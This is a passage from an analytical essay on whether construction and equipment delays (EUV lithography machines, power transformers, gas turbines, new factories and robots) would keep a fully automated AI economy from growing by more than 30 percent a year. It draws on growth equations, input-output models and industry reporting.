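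Better software can also substitute for more EUV machines. According to Dylan Patel, an H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 is a much weaker model. If AI companies keep getting more out of each chip, the useful work that chips do can grow faster than the number of EUV machines.

How much computing an automated economy would need is even less certain. Dwarkesh Patel mentions estimates, which he calls hand-wavy, that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. A gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 H100s with their cooling and networking, and chips can work around the clock. On that basis, one gigawatt could do the work of about 3 million full-time employees, and 200 GW of new chips a year would add the equivalent of 600 million workers a year. The world would then have plenty of EUV machines. But if AI needed a hundred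 times as much computing per worker, the same chips would add the equivalent of only 6 million workers a year, and the shortage of EUV machines would be severe.

### Would chipmaking limit an automated economy?

Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, has estimated how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings. Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, reports his main result, which is that output would double roughly every year. Readers commenting on the first article in his series asked whether chipmaking would allow such fast growth.

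One reader had long thought that advanced chips might be the main obstacle, since the industry would have to double its output every year with roughly current technology. On balance, the reader still expected a fairly fast expansion, but wanted Binder to examine the problem.

Binder answered that he was asking how fast an economy could grow with today's technology if people arranged all of it for growth, not how fast the present economy will speed up. In such an economy, he argued, chips would be a small part of physical capital even if AI workers were quite expensive. If chip plants took longer to build than other plants, the economy could compensate by putting more resources into them. He allowed that growth might slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing than a human brain, though he did not expect this to last. He admitted that he had not studied chipmaking in detail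 and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger industries.

The reader was not persuaded, since the question was whether money could buy such a large expansion of such a complicated industry. The reader added that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another reader suggested that EUV might be hard to scale quickly, while older kinds of chip were not.

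The first reader is right that an input can become a bottleneck even if it is a small share of capital. The small share only delays this. In the worked example, four doublings take about eleven years, and by then growth has clearly begun to slow. Binder's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that chipmaking would grow as fast as other industries if it received enough investment. His growth calculations cannot test that claim because they use tables of what each industry buys from the others, which average EUV machines together with much simpler machinery.

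At least one detailed estimate supports the other side. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone who has spent more than three years introducing AI into chip factories, considers what would happen if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. It estimates that production of advanced chips would grow by 17 or 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 percent, though it describes the size of the gain as a guess. The estimate also covers only the first few years, when most of the robots' work would go into plants and machines that people had already designed. It is a reason to expect a slow start, but weaker evidence of how fast chipmaking could grow once robots had built new factories for lithography machines and their mirrors.

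## How long delays must be to prevent explosive growth

Premise 5 is that delays like those of the 2020s are long enough to keep an economy from growing by 30 percent a year. But an economy can keep growing while buyers wait for turbines, because turbines ordered in earlier years are still arriving. Delay slows growth by tying up resources. The steel and labour in a half-built factory produce nothing until the factory opens, and meanwhile nobody can use them to make other machines.

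In models that include this cost, delays have to be surprisingly long to keep growth below 30 percent a year once AI and robots do all the work. But delays can easily postpone such growth by several years.

### Growth when every machine arrives late

Consider an economy without human workers that puts everything it makes into new machines and buildings. Let a be the rate at which its capital would grow if new capital started working immediately. Now suppose that everything takes T years to build. The capital that starts working today then comes from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), and so

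g = a × exp(−gT)

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of articles from 2026, Damon Binder estimates that *a* would be close to 0.8 per year in a fully automated economy. We can find *g* by trial and error. With a one-year delay, for example, *g* is 0.49, because 0.8 × exp(−0.49) is 0.49.

| Delay on all new capital | g | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 123% | 10 months |
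| 1 year | 0.49 | 63% | 17 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 46% | 22 months |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 31% | 31 months |
| 8 years | 0.18 | 20% | 45 months |

Growth falls below 30 percent a year when the delay exceeds about four and a quarter years. Even with a five-year delay for every machine and building in the economy, output would grow by 27 percent a year, about nine times the recent rate.

Most of a five-year wait for a turbine does not belong in T, because an order in a queue uses no steel or labor. A queue can add to T indirectly if a developer finishes the rest of a power plant two years before its turbine arrives, since the plant then stands idle. But a developer who knows the delivery date can avoid this by starting construction later.

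T, the average delay, is also shorter than the construction time of a large project. As Binder points out, builders pour the foundations at the start and install the last machines just before the opening, so the average dollar is spent about halfway through construction. An average delay of four and a quarter years therefore means projects that take more than eight years to build.

When delays are long, the productivity of the machines matters less than one might expect. With a delay of four years, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth from 31 to 44 percent a year, while halving the delay raises it slightly more, to 46 percent. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same equation to explain why delays reduce growth more in economies that could otherwise grow faster. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly finds that building time sets the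 limit on the growth of a single industry without competitors if its plants take much longer to build than to pay for their own expansion.

The equation makes explosive growth look easier than it would be, partly because it ignores depreciation, the wearing out of machines and buildings. Depreciation matters more when replacements also arrive late. If 10 percent of capital wears out every year and a is still 0.8 after subtracting replacements, the longest delay that allows 30 percent growth falls from four and a quarter years to three and a half. Economists call this kind of delay "time to build", and a 2008 growth model by Bambi combines it with depreciation, according to *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025). In such models the history of investment also matters, because a burst of investment becomes a burst of new capacity T years later, so growth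 could be quite uneven in the first years.

The equation also assumes that nobody consumes anything. Ignoring depreciation again, an economy that reinvests only half of its output has an a of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and can tolerate far less delay:

| Share of output reinvested | Longest delay that allows growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 years |
| 75% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| 40% | 9 months |

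If people consumed more than about two thirds of output, growth would stay below 30 percent even without any delay. Premise 5 is therefore much more plausible for an economy that consumes a lot than for one that reinvests nearly everything, and anyone who holds it has to make a claim about saving as well as construction.

### Investment that catches up gradually

In the equation above, no new capital arrives until T years have passed. Erdil and Besiroglu use a gentler kind of delay in an appendix to their paper. Investors want to spend a share s of output on new capital, and actual investment moves towards that amount gradually:

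Y = A × K

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

Here K is capital, including AI workers, and Y is output. A is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year, I is actual investment, and η is the speed at which it catches up. The average delay is 1/η years. When η is 0.5 a year, for example, the average delay is two years, and investment closes half of any gap in about 17 months. Growth eventually settles at

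g = (η / 2) × (√(1 + 4sA/η) − 1)

If investment adjusts instantly, g equals sA, which corresponds to a in the simpler equation. If η equals sA, growth is 62 percent of what it would be without delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think the average delay is probably a few years, which would slow growth by a moderate factor. They consider this effect small compared with their uncertainty about A and s.

If sA is 0.8, growth in this model stays above 30 percent a year until the average delay reaches 7.8 years, almost twice the limit for a fixed delay. Some of the capital arrives early and produces more capital, which more than makes up for what arrives late. Real investment probably lies between the two models, because a turbine maker can add a shift within weeks, while a new transformer plant produces nothing for its first few years.

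Erdil and Besiroglu are a little too quick to set aside the effect of delays. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that AI workers costing $15,000 each would bring growth to a continuous rate of 0.30 a year, or 35 percent annually, in an economy that saved 20 percent of its output. An average delay of two years would reduce that to 23 percent, which is no longer explosive. The economy would have to save about 27 percent to make up the difference. That is a modest increase, and several East Asian countries have saved more.

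They also estimate that delays start to matter at about 18 months. This assumes that a dollar of capital produces 67 cents of output a year, but their estimate for the 20 percent saving rate implies $1.50. With the higher figure, delays start to matter at about eight months. Their general conclusion, that only much slower adjustment would prevent explosive growth, still holds because it depends on how η compares with sA. But they should have given more attention to delays of a few years.

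### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Both models need a value for growth without delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives one from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, coal and electricity. Binder combines the tables for 398 industries with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly these wear out. He then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. This is the self-reproduction rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate.

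In the fastest-growing economy every industry expands at the same rate g, and its products have three uses:

output = materials + replacements + new capital

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The list x gives each industry's output. A previously meant output per dollar of capital, but here it is a table of the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output. D is a similar table for replacing worn-out capital, and B lists the machines and buildings each industry must own per dollar of yearly output. All the industries can grow in step with positive output at only one rate, g. An industry with expensive plant lowers g more if many other industries depend on it.

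Robots and computers replace the workers. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the thinking for about 130. At these costs, the self-reproduction rate is 0.56 a year if plants run as they did in the survey data. It is 0.79 if they run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, which the Census Bureau asks manufacturers to assume in its question about emergency production. At the higher rate, each dollar of capital adds 79 cents of new capital a year, after the cost of materials and replacements.

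The result does not depend much on cheap robots. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate with plants running day and night falls to 0.46, which is still 58 percent a year. The economy's composition matters more. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction 20 percent instead of 5.

To include delay, Binder multiplies the capital that each industry needs by exp(gT), because capital under construction has to be paid for long before it works. He uses one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. These are averages, so a factory that takes a year to build has a lag of about six months. With plants running day and night, yearly growth is as follows:

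| Equipment lag | No lag for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120% | 97% | 82% | 63% |
| 3 months | 101% | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| 6 months | 90% | 79% | 72% | 58% |

Most factories currently take one to two years to build, which corresponds to the two middle columns, where growth is at least 72 percent a year. The simple equation gives almost the same answers as the table when both lags are equal, so it is a fair guide to longer delays that the table leaves out. If equipment arrived immediately, structures would need an average lag of roughly six or seven years to bring growth down to 30 percent, which means power plants and factories would have to take twelve years or more to build.

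Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces the two lags with separate ones for each industry. It leaves out the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers because they measure the queue, not the time it takes to make the machine. For a power transformer, it uses three months of factory time. With these lags, the self-reproduction rate is 0.68 a year, or 97 percent annual growth. The lags assume robot crews and no waiting for permits, so this is a very favourable case. But the distinction between queueing and making does not depend on robots, and it removes most of the support that five-year waits seem to give premise 5.

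Binder also adds the costs one by one. These are the resulting growth rates per year:

| Costs included | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computers | 75% | 120% |
| Poorer ores and replacement of fossil fuels | 67% | 101% |
| Lags of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for structures | 57% | 80% |
| Consumption | 26% | 38% |

In the second column, lags lower growth by about 20 percentage points and consumption lowers it by more than 40. The last row uses a standard economic formula for how people divide income between present and future consumption. Nobody knows whether people would follow it in an economy that doubled every year or two, and countries competing for power might save far more. In that row, growth is only slightly above 30 percent in one column and slightly below it in the other, so somewhat longer lags would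 be enough to determine whether growth was explosive.

Energy is the other weak point. The third row doubles the capital that mining and drilling require, to account for the higher cost of replacing fossil fuels. When Binder models an all-electric economy directly, the rate without lags falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. That storage would not last through the night, so a reliable solar economy would need even more capital. At 0.45, the simple equation puts growth below 30 percent once the average delay exceeds about two years.

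### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery to grow that fast, so Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how long changing that mix would take.

A simple version has an automated sector that grows at its own rate g while the rest of the economy also invests in it. If the old economy contributes a share f of its output every year, and each dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of capital, total output has doubled after

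t = ln(1 + gv/f) / g

years. The United States puts about 13 percent of its output into physical capital. If all of that went into the automated sector, output would double in about five years. If only 0.1 percent did, doubling would take about twelve. So a small group of investors could start the process, and caution among the rest would cost the economy several years but would not slow its eventual growth.

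The full version has 71 industries and an imaginary planner who decides at every moment how much each industry produces and which new plants to build. No industry can produce more than its existing capacity allows. People keep consuming exactly what they do now, and net exports stay fixed. The planner aims to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries at the largest possible scale.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what the planner wants. Utilities, which include electricity, grow the slowest of the key industries. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is less to divert from other uses, and each new power plant needs a lot of capital. Since every industry needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

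| Utilities output | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | after 4.3 years | after 2.4 years |
| Quadruples | after 6.2 years | after 3.8 years |
| Reaches eight times its starting level | after 7.7 years | after 4.9 years |

This table leaves out construction lags. With average lags of about four to six months, the first doubling takes about four years instead of 2.4, even with plants running day and night. If the economy also reinvests at most half of its output, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. If it reinvests at most 30 percent and the lag is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

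In this optimistic model, the energy supply first doubles in four years, which is growth of 19 percent a year, and then doubles again in 2.3 years, which is 35 percent a year. Growth therefore stays below the explosive rate of 30 percent for the first few years after full automation, and the limit view is right about that period. But the transition takes so long mainly because the economy has too few plants of the right kind. Once it has built them, delays of this length no longer keep growth below the explosive rate, so Premise 5 is wrong if it means that such an economy could never grow explosively.

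Converting old factories would not help much. Binder lets the planner break up existing buildings and machines and reuse the parts, but this would save only a few months even if almost nothing went to waste. Most existing capital produces things that people need, and much of the rest is housing.

Doubling electricity in four years would also require a very large increase in equipment. The United States has about 1,300 GW of power plants. If the extra electricity came entirely from new plants of the same kind, builders would have to add more than 300 GW a year on average, three times the planned 2030 output capacity of all the world's gas turbine factories. The figure would be lower if existing plants ran for more hours and higher if the new capacity were solar. Yearly transformer deliveries would have to rise from the 6 percent of the existing stock assumed earlier to about 22 percent.

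The planner manages this by building the factories first. Transformer makers have been slower, and several of their new American plants will open six or seven years after waits began to lengthen. About half of that time passed before the makers committed to building the plants, and construction takes the rest.

### Where the backlogs contradict the model

The planner always knows what the economy will need, so turbine factories exist before the power plants that need turbines, and no backlog forms. Demand surprised real turbine makers, and they still disagree about whether it will last. The backlogs of the 2020s are therefore direct evidence that investors respond later than the planner would.

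This makes a slow start likely, perhaps taking several years longer than Binder's four. It is weaker evidence about growth after that. A maker who hesitates for three years ties up no steel or labour while waiting, so the hesitation should not be counted in T. Once an economy has doubled a couple of times, makers would also have much better reason to build ahead of their orders. They could still build too much, as turbine makers did in 2002, and a glut that frightened investors in one essential industry could interrupt growth later.

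The backlogs also suggest that the model's industries are too broad. Part 2 treats all machinery as one industry, so a farm equipment plant can in effect switch to making turbines overnight. Part 1 has 398 industries, but the government reports capital for only about 70 groups of them, and Binder assumes that every industry in a group needs the same amount of capital per dollar of output. In the model, a turbine maker therefore needs no more capital per dollar of output than a lawnmower maker, and a transformer maker needs no more than a washing machine maker.

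Broad industry categories are not obviously too optimistic for an economy that has already settled into its fastest-growing mix. Binder's self-reproduction rate falls from 0.79 to 0.71 when he uses 71 industries instead of 398, because averaging also hides the industries that can grow fastest. But broad categories are a serious problem for modeling the transition to that mix, because the model's planner starts with an average stock of machinery, while a real economy would start with only a handful of EUV mirror workshops and blade foundries.

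A long production time for a single product matters little once growth is under way. Suppose one essential machine accounts for 1 percent of all capital, and everything else arrives immediately. If a is 0.8, that machine could take 20 years to build and the economy could still grow by 30 percent a year, as long as makers always started enough of them 20 years ahead. But during the first 20 years, the economy would have only the machines that makers had begun before the boom. In practice nobody makes anything that slowly, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale when a turbine maker first has to train specialists and find a new foundry. The reader who worried about chips in the discussion of Binder's first article raised essentially this objection.

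Binder's (2026) argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* deals better with shortages of labour than with shortages of equipment. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but reassigning workers does not supply an EUV lithography machine, and training someone to make the machine's mirrors would take years.

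The backlogs are much weaker evidence about full automation, because today's factories depend on people. A shortage of experienced mirror makers doesn't tell us how many mirrors robots could make. The model assumes that AI and robots can do all the work from the first day, so it leaves out the years when they are still spreading. Binder accepts that adoption will take time but expects it to delay explosive growth by only a few years. A partly automated economy might also grow quickly before then. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that having AI direct human workers could bring a gain of up to tenfold within a few years. One reader of Forethought's interview with Binder accepted that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but thought they reveal very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the model assumes near-perfect planning as well as full automation.

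Using American data matters less for the general result. With a coarser method that treats labour as free, Binder finds self-reproduction rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. The United States has a rate of 0.54, exactly the average. He excludes Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. He found no reliable figures for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

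American tables are a poor guide to goods that America does not make. The model assumes a closed economy, so it counts imported machines as if American industry could produce them in its usual way. But no American company makes EUV machines, and American buyers import many of their large transformers. The model's planner therefore begins with lithography capacity that only the Netherlands has, and a country that had to build it from nothing would need longer than Binder's transition allows. The tables are also from 2017, before the shortages began, but higher transformer prices since then would hardly change the self-reproduction rate because transformers are a small part of all capital.

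Finally, Binder counts physical output, while explosive growth is usually defined by inflation-adjusted world output, and the two can grow at different rates regardless of how long transformers take to arrive. If machines became very cheap and people spent most of their money on things that robots could not supply, such as live music or care from another person, measured output could grow more slowly than the number of machines. And a fourfold increase in American electricity would not make world output grow by 30 percent if other countries had not automated.

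## What AI-directed design and manufacturing could shorten

Premise 6 is that advanced AI would not shorten the delays much. Whether this is true depends on the stage, because different stages are limited by different things. Designing a transformer takes expert thought, which AI could supply cheaply. Winding its coils takes manual work by people or robots. Drying it takes hours in an oven, and more thought or staff would not shorten that time.

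### A large transformer

Manufacturers build few large transformers from each design, an average of 1.3 according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). Once the design is ready, workers stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, wind insulated copper into coils and lower the coils onto the core. They dry the assembly, seal it in a steel tank, fill the tank with oil under vacuum and test the transformer at high voltage.

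| Stage | Time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1–2 weeks for an ordinary design | Expert thought |
| Purchased parts | Up to 5 months for high-voltage bushings | Standard designs, more suppliers |
| Winding, drying, assembly and testing | 20–80 days | Hands and machines, except for drying |
| Transport | Depends on the route | Faster permits, more special railcars |
| Installation | Depends on the site | Hands |

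The production time comes from *Reliable Manufacturing Process* by Vir (2024), who runs engineering at the American maker Prolec GE Waukesha. The engineering time comes from a Taishan Transformer sales guide. Large or unusual units probably take longer.

Bushings are the insulated terminals that carry current through the wall of a transformer's tank. Makers usually order them specially for each transformer. With no queue at the factory, a customer might wait two weeks for the design, five months for the bushings and four weeks for final assembly and testing. That adds up to six to seven months, close to the shortest waits before the pandemic.

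If AI cut the design time to nothing, this customer would save two weeks, compared with more than three months if the maker had the right bushings in stock. But a maker can keep bushings in stock only if many transformers use the same ones. AI could help engineers find a few designs that suit most substations, but utilities would have to agree to use them. Some American utilities already commit to one supplier for two to five years, and the supplier can deliver transformers more quickly after the first one.

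In 2026, however, buyers of the largest units wait at least 24 months, and production accounts for at most about 11 percent of that. Faster production would help mainly by raising output. A plant with room for 20 transformers makes about 91 a year if each one spends 80 days there, and about 183 if each spends 40 days, so the queue moves twice as fast.

Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process* explains that much of the work is manual because makers build so few units of each design. Engineers have to program every movement of an ordinary industrial robot in advance, so these robots suit long runs of identical products. Binder points out that robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but could not see or think. An AI that planned the arm's movements could make robots worthwhile even for a single transformer, which would matter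 far more than faster design.

Automation can save a lot of labour and time when products are more alike. ABB Review (2001) describes a transformer factory in Athens, Georgia, where customers chose from an online range of options. Automated tank-making and coil-winding equipment helped ABB halve labour costs and cut production times by 90 percent, long before modern AI. These figures come from ABB, which was promoting its own showcase factory. Large power transformers also vary more than that factory's products, so the same savings would be harder to achieve with them.

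A large transformer can weigh 410 tons, and in 2014 North America had only about 30 of the special railcars that carry such loads. For road transport, each state along the route has to issue a permit, sometimes after inspecting bridges. AI could prepare the applications in minutes, but the states would still have to approve them. At the site, workers refit the radiators and bushings and refill the tank with oil.

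### A large gas turbine

Turbine makers sell the same model many times, so each order needs less design work. The slow part is obtaining large metal parts. Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out* cites Siemens Energy staff as saying that castings and forgings, including blades and rotors, remain the tightest bottleneck. BloombergNEF also lists special alloys, generators and control systems as possible shortages.

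The blades nearest the flame are the hardest parts to make, because they work in gas hotter than their melting point and survive only with internal cooling. A foundry makes a wax model of the blade, coats it with ceramic, melts out the wax and pours in molten alloy. In the most demanding blades, the metal has to solidify slowly as a single crystal, since cracks tend to start where crystals meet. Workers then machine the blade and add cooling holes. Sulzer's *Pushing the Limits of Reengineering* reports more than 450 holes in some parts.

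Foundries can't cool castings much faster, but they can reduce the number that fail inspection. If 60 percent of a foundry's blades pass and better control raises this to 90 percent, the foundry will ship 50 percent more blades from the same furnaces. Finding the cause of a defect takes expert thought, so AI could plausibly help with it. Sulzer already uses computer simulations to predict how the metal will flow and solidify.

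After casting and forging, the work requires very large machines and careful operators. Cutting Tool Engineering describes lathes that can turn a 200-ton rotor and castings that are worth $100,000 before machining. Assembly's *Siemens Plant Puts a Charge Into U.S. Manufacturing* reports that one 274-megawatt turbine has more than 7,000 parts, with tolerances of a few thousandths of an inch. AI could watch for errors and keep the machines running for more hours a day, but to increase output further, manufacturers need more lathes and workers.

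If Musk is right that everything except the blades and vanes is now available 12 to 18 months sooner, a plentiful supply of those parts would cut a five-year wait to three and a half to four years. A large turbine took at least 18 months to build around 2000, so much of the remaining wait would be the queue for everything else.

Installation time depends on how much work the designers leave for the site. GE advertises that 20 people can install its small LM2500XPRESS turbine in about 14 days. The factory does up to 95 percent of the assembly, and the installers make 27 electrical connections instead of more than 130. A large power station also needs heavy foundations and often a steam turbine, so it takes far longer. But if engineers had time to redesign the station, they could presumably move some of its site work to a factory too.

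### A new factory

Existing plants can speed up only so far before makers need new ones.

| Stage | Time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies widely | Faster official decisions |
| New assembly plant, including equipment | Usually 10–12 months in China, 6–9 at best; two years or more in most Western countries | Better planning, more hands |
| Refitting an existing car plant | 6–10 months in the United States | Better planning, more hands |
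| Machine tools | Depends on the toolmakers' own queues | More toolmaking capacity |
| Training | Under a year for simple assembly, several years for turbine work | AI instruction, robots |
| Approval by utilities | Up to several years | Faster audits, less cautious buyers |

The construction times are for robot and car factories and come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. A transformer plant may take longer to build because it also needs heavy cranes, drying ovens and a high-voltage test hall.

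Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Concrete takes as long to set in China as in the West, so most of the gap in construction time must come from permits, planning and the number of people on site. AI could do much of the planning, design the production line while builders are still pouring the foundations, and train workers on a simulation before the machines arrive. In the simple equation used earlier, cutting the average construction lag from two years to one would raise growth from 46 to 63 percent a year.

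Production of machine tools is harder to speed up. Factories of all kinds need them, and Binder expects them to be scarce at the start of an industrial boom. Extra planning could help decide which factory should get the next large lathe, but it would not produce one that nobody has begun to build.

### The case for a tenfold gain

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) reach their estimate of a tenfold gain in physical output from AI-directed human workers by multiplying three factors:

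| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | AI instructions bring ordinary workers closer to the best |
| Better organisations | About 3 | AI management brings ordinary firms closer to the best |
| More manual workers | About 2 | People move from desk jobs that AI has taken over |

Together these make twelve, or roughly ten. None of them requires a new kind of machine.

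Output at GE's Greenville turbine factory grew fourfold before 2001, which lends some support to the factor of three. If the 600 people it hired were the only change in its workforce, output per worker roughly tripled. But the factory started with idle capacity, which turbine makers in 2026 don't have.

Another GE plant in Greenville, which makes blades for aircraft engines, had less room to improve. GE reports that its managers had already removed the obvious waste by the time they reorganised the busiest production line. They regrouped the machines, refined each task and cleared bottlenecks, and throughput rose by 25 percent. Tripling output would take five such improvements in a row. Turbine and transformer makers have had several years of strong demand in which to find the easy improvements, so they seem more likely to raise output by a factor well below three. Less well-run firms in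 other industries may have more to gain.

The estimate also assumes that the machines do not limit how much the workers can produce. Suppose a factory's machines stay the same and its output rises with the 0.6 power of labour, a common rule of thumb. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, then multiply output by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, instead of by four. Output rises about sevenfold in total if better organisation also triples what workers and machines produce together, but only about 4.4-fold (12^0.6) if it triples just the workers' productivity.

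Even a gain of this size would be large enough to make growth explosive for a while. If output rises 4.4-fold in less than about five and a half years, it grows by more than 30 percent a year. For a tenfold rise, the limit is almost nine years. Because the improvement happens only once, the economy would then need more machines, and eventually more robots, to keep growing as fast.

GE Vernova would clear its 116 GW queue in less than two years if it produced three times its target of 20 GW a year, and in about seven months if it produced ten times the target. But it could reach such output only if the foundries that supply it grew as fast.

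### What equipment makers have changed so far

ASML is trying to shorten production more than any other maker considered here. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML until recently took about 22 weeks to ship an EUV machine after starting it in the clean room. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that the company was looking at cutting this to 15 or 16 weeks.

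If clean-room space limits output, the same rooms could then produce 38 to 47 percent more machines. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, so building the machines faster could account for the whole increase. ASML would still need enough mirrors and other parts, and it was still working toward the shorter build time when Dassen described it.

ASML plans to do less testing without lowering quality, give production the clean-room space that researchers now use, and work with suppliers on their bottlenecks. Dassen did not credit AI with any of this. AI could probably help engineers decide which tests they can safely drop, but it could not help with the clean-room space. ASML can reassign that space only once, and doing so may slow work on future machines.

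GE Vernova is saving time by fitting out old factories instead of building new ones. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that much of the capacity for 30 GW a year will fit inside the existing plants. The hundreds of new machines it has installed are ordinary investment and don't show what AI can do. The company is also developing solid-state transformers, which use power electronics to do part of the work of a conventional transformer. It has early prototypes and expects orders as soon as 2027.

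In August 2026, *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch* (Vaughan) reported that Musk's rocket company was preparing a factory to make its own turbine blades. *马斯克解决发电瓶颈！SpaceX要自产“燃气轮机叶片”* (董), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that SpaceX bought about 830 acres in Bastrop, Texas, between March and June and advertised for engineers who know high-temperature alloys. Musk says the foundry could bring turbines into service up to 18 months earlier.

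So far this is only an intention, and a researcher who searched Texas environmental and building records found no permit or construction filing for the foundry. The Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas says SpaceX has relevant experience, since the pumps in its Raptor rocket engines need the same alloys, furnaces and skilled workers. The clean-energy entrepreneur Jigar Shah thinks people who believe in the plan don't understand how to build infrastructure. Even if the plan succeeds, the saving Musk describes would come from a new foundry, not from AI.

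No maker of transformers, turbines or lithography machines appears to have published a measurement of how much AI shortens its design or production time. The case for large gains therefore rests on what AI can do in other fields and on how well factories responded to earlier changes in management and equipment.

Evidence from robots is also thin. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They found that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could not yet do much useful work. Even a robot that reliably handled parts on a car line would need many more skills to connect the windings of a one-off transformer.

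### Skills, ovens and approvals

Klaus Brun and Rainer Kurz, two engineers with long experience in the industry, doubt that turbine makers can expand quickly. In Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025), they write that a skilled workforce takes years to build, even with better training and AI-supported tools. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning workers can't fully put it into words. ABB's *Inside the test hall* similarly reports that transformer test technicians need many years to qualify.

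Each new technician needs years of training, but once an AI system has learned to interpret a transformer test, every factory can use a copy of it. Learning the skill the first time would still be slow, because the system would need cameras and sensors in real workshops, practice on expensive parts, and help from firms that guard their methods. A shortage of skilled people could therefore last for several years and then end suddenly.

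Brun and Kurz also expect extra shifts and longer hours to raise output only marginally. That expectation is hard to reconcile with what GE did at Greenville around 2000, although GE could probably find experienced turbine workers more easily then.

Inventing a new process takes longer than learning an old one. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a dedicated group at Pratt & Whitney took about ten years to develop single-crystal turbine blades, whereas comparable advances in turbines have typically taken thirty or more. One famous success is weak evidence, but it suggests that concentrated effort can save decades. AI could provide a lot of that effort, but it would still have to wait for each trial blade to cool and be tested.

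Fixed process times are a limited objection because they cannot explain a two-year wait for a transformer. Moisture weakens a transformer's insulation, so Vir's company heats the core and coils under vacuum until they contain less than 0.5 percent moisture. After filling the tank with oil, workers have to wait again before the high-voltage tests. The whole production process, including these waits, usually takes no more than 80 days.

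Drying time does not cap output, because makers can add ovens. If drying takes a week, one oven dries 52 transformers a year and three ovens dry 156. Makers can also speed up drying. Virginia Transformer, for example, heats the core and coils with solvent vapour, which is quicker than hot air.

Customer approval is a more serious obstacle for new companies. The U.S. Department of Energy found that a transformer maker can need several years to qualify as a supplier to a utility. The utility audits the maker's production, checks its certificates and inspects the factory. This caution is justified, because a failed transformer can cause a power cut and take months to replace. AI could prepare the documents and monitor every step of production, but a new factory would still lack a ten-year record of its transformers working reliably.

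Buyers partly control how long approval takes. Dassen said that ASML's customers were open to less testing if it meant more machines, and utilities might also relax their rules if the shortage became costly enough. Established makers have an advantage because buyers already trust them. If they were the only ones able to expand, growth would be slower than if newcomers could also enter, as GCL did in polysilicon.

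### Robots need factories too

Many of the extra workers would have to be robots, which are also made in factories. Denain and Rivière find that robot output cannot rise much above its present trend until new plants open. For humanoids, opening one takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in the West. They also expect a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak motion into slow, strong motion at a robot's joints. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, present supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

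After the first delay, however, robot production could grow very quickly. In one scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when makers are producing 200,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Across both ranges, production would grow by 96 to 268 percent a year for three years. Reducer makers could expand 10- to 30-fold over the same period, since reducers need far less precision than chips and no clean rooms.

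Such growth is easier from a small base. If one robot does the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, 10 million robots would add the equivalent of 40 million workers a year, or about 1 percent of the world's workforce. That is too few to transform the whole economy at once, but almost certainly far more than all the turbine and transformer factories employ. Robots could therefore relieve those industries long before they were common elsewhere.

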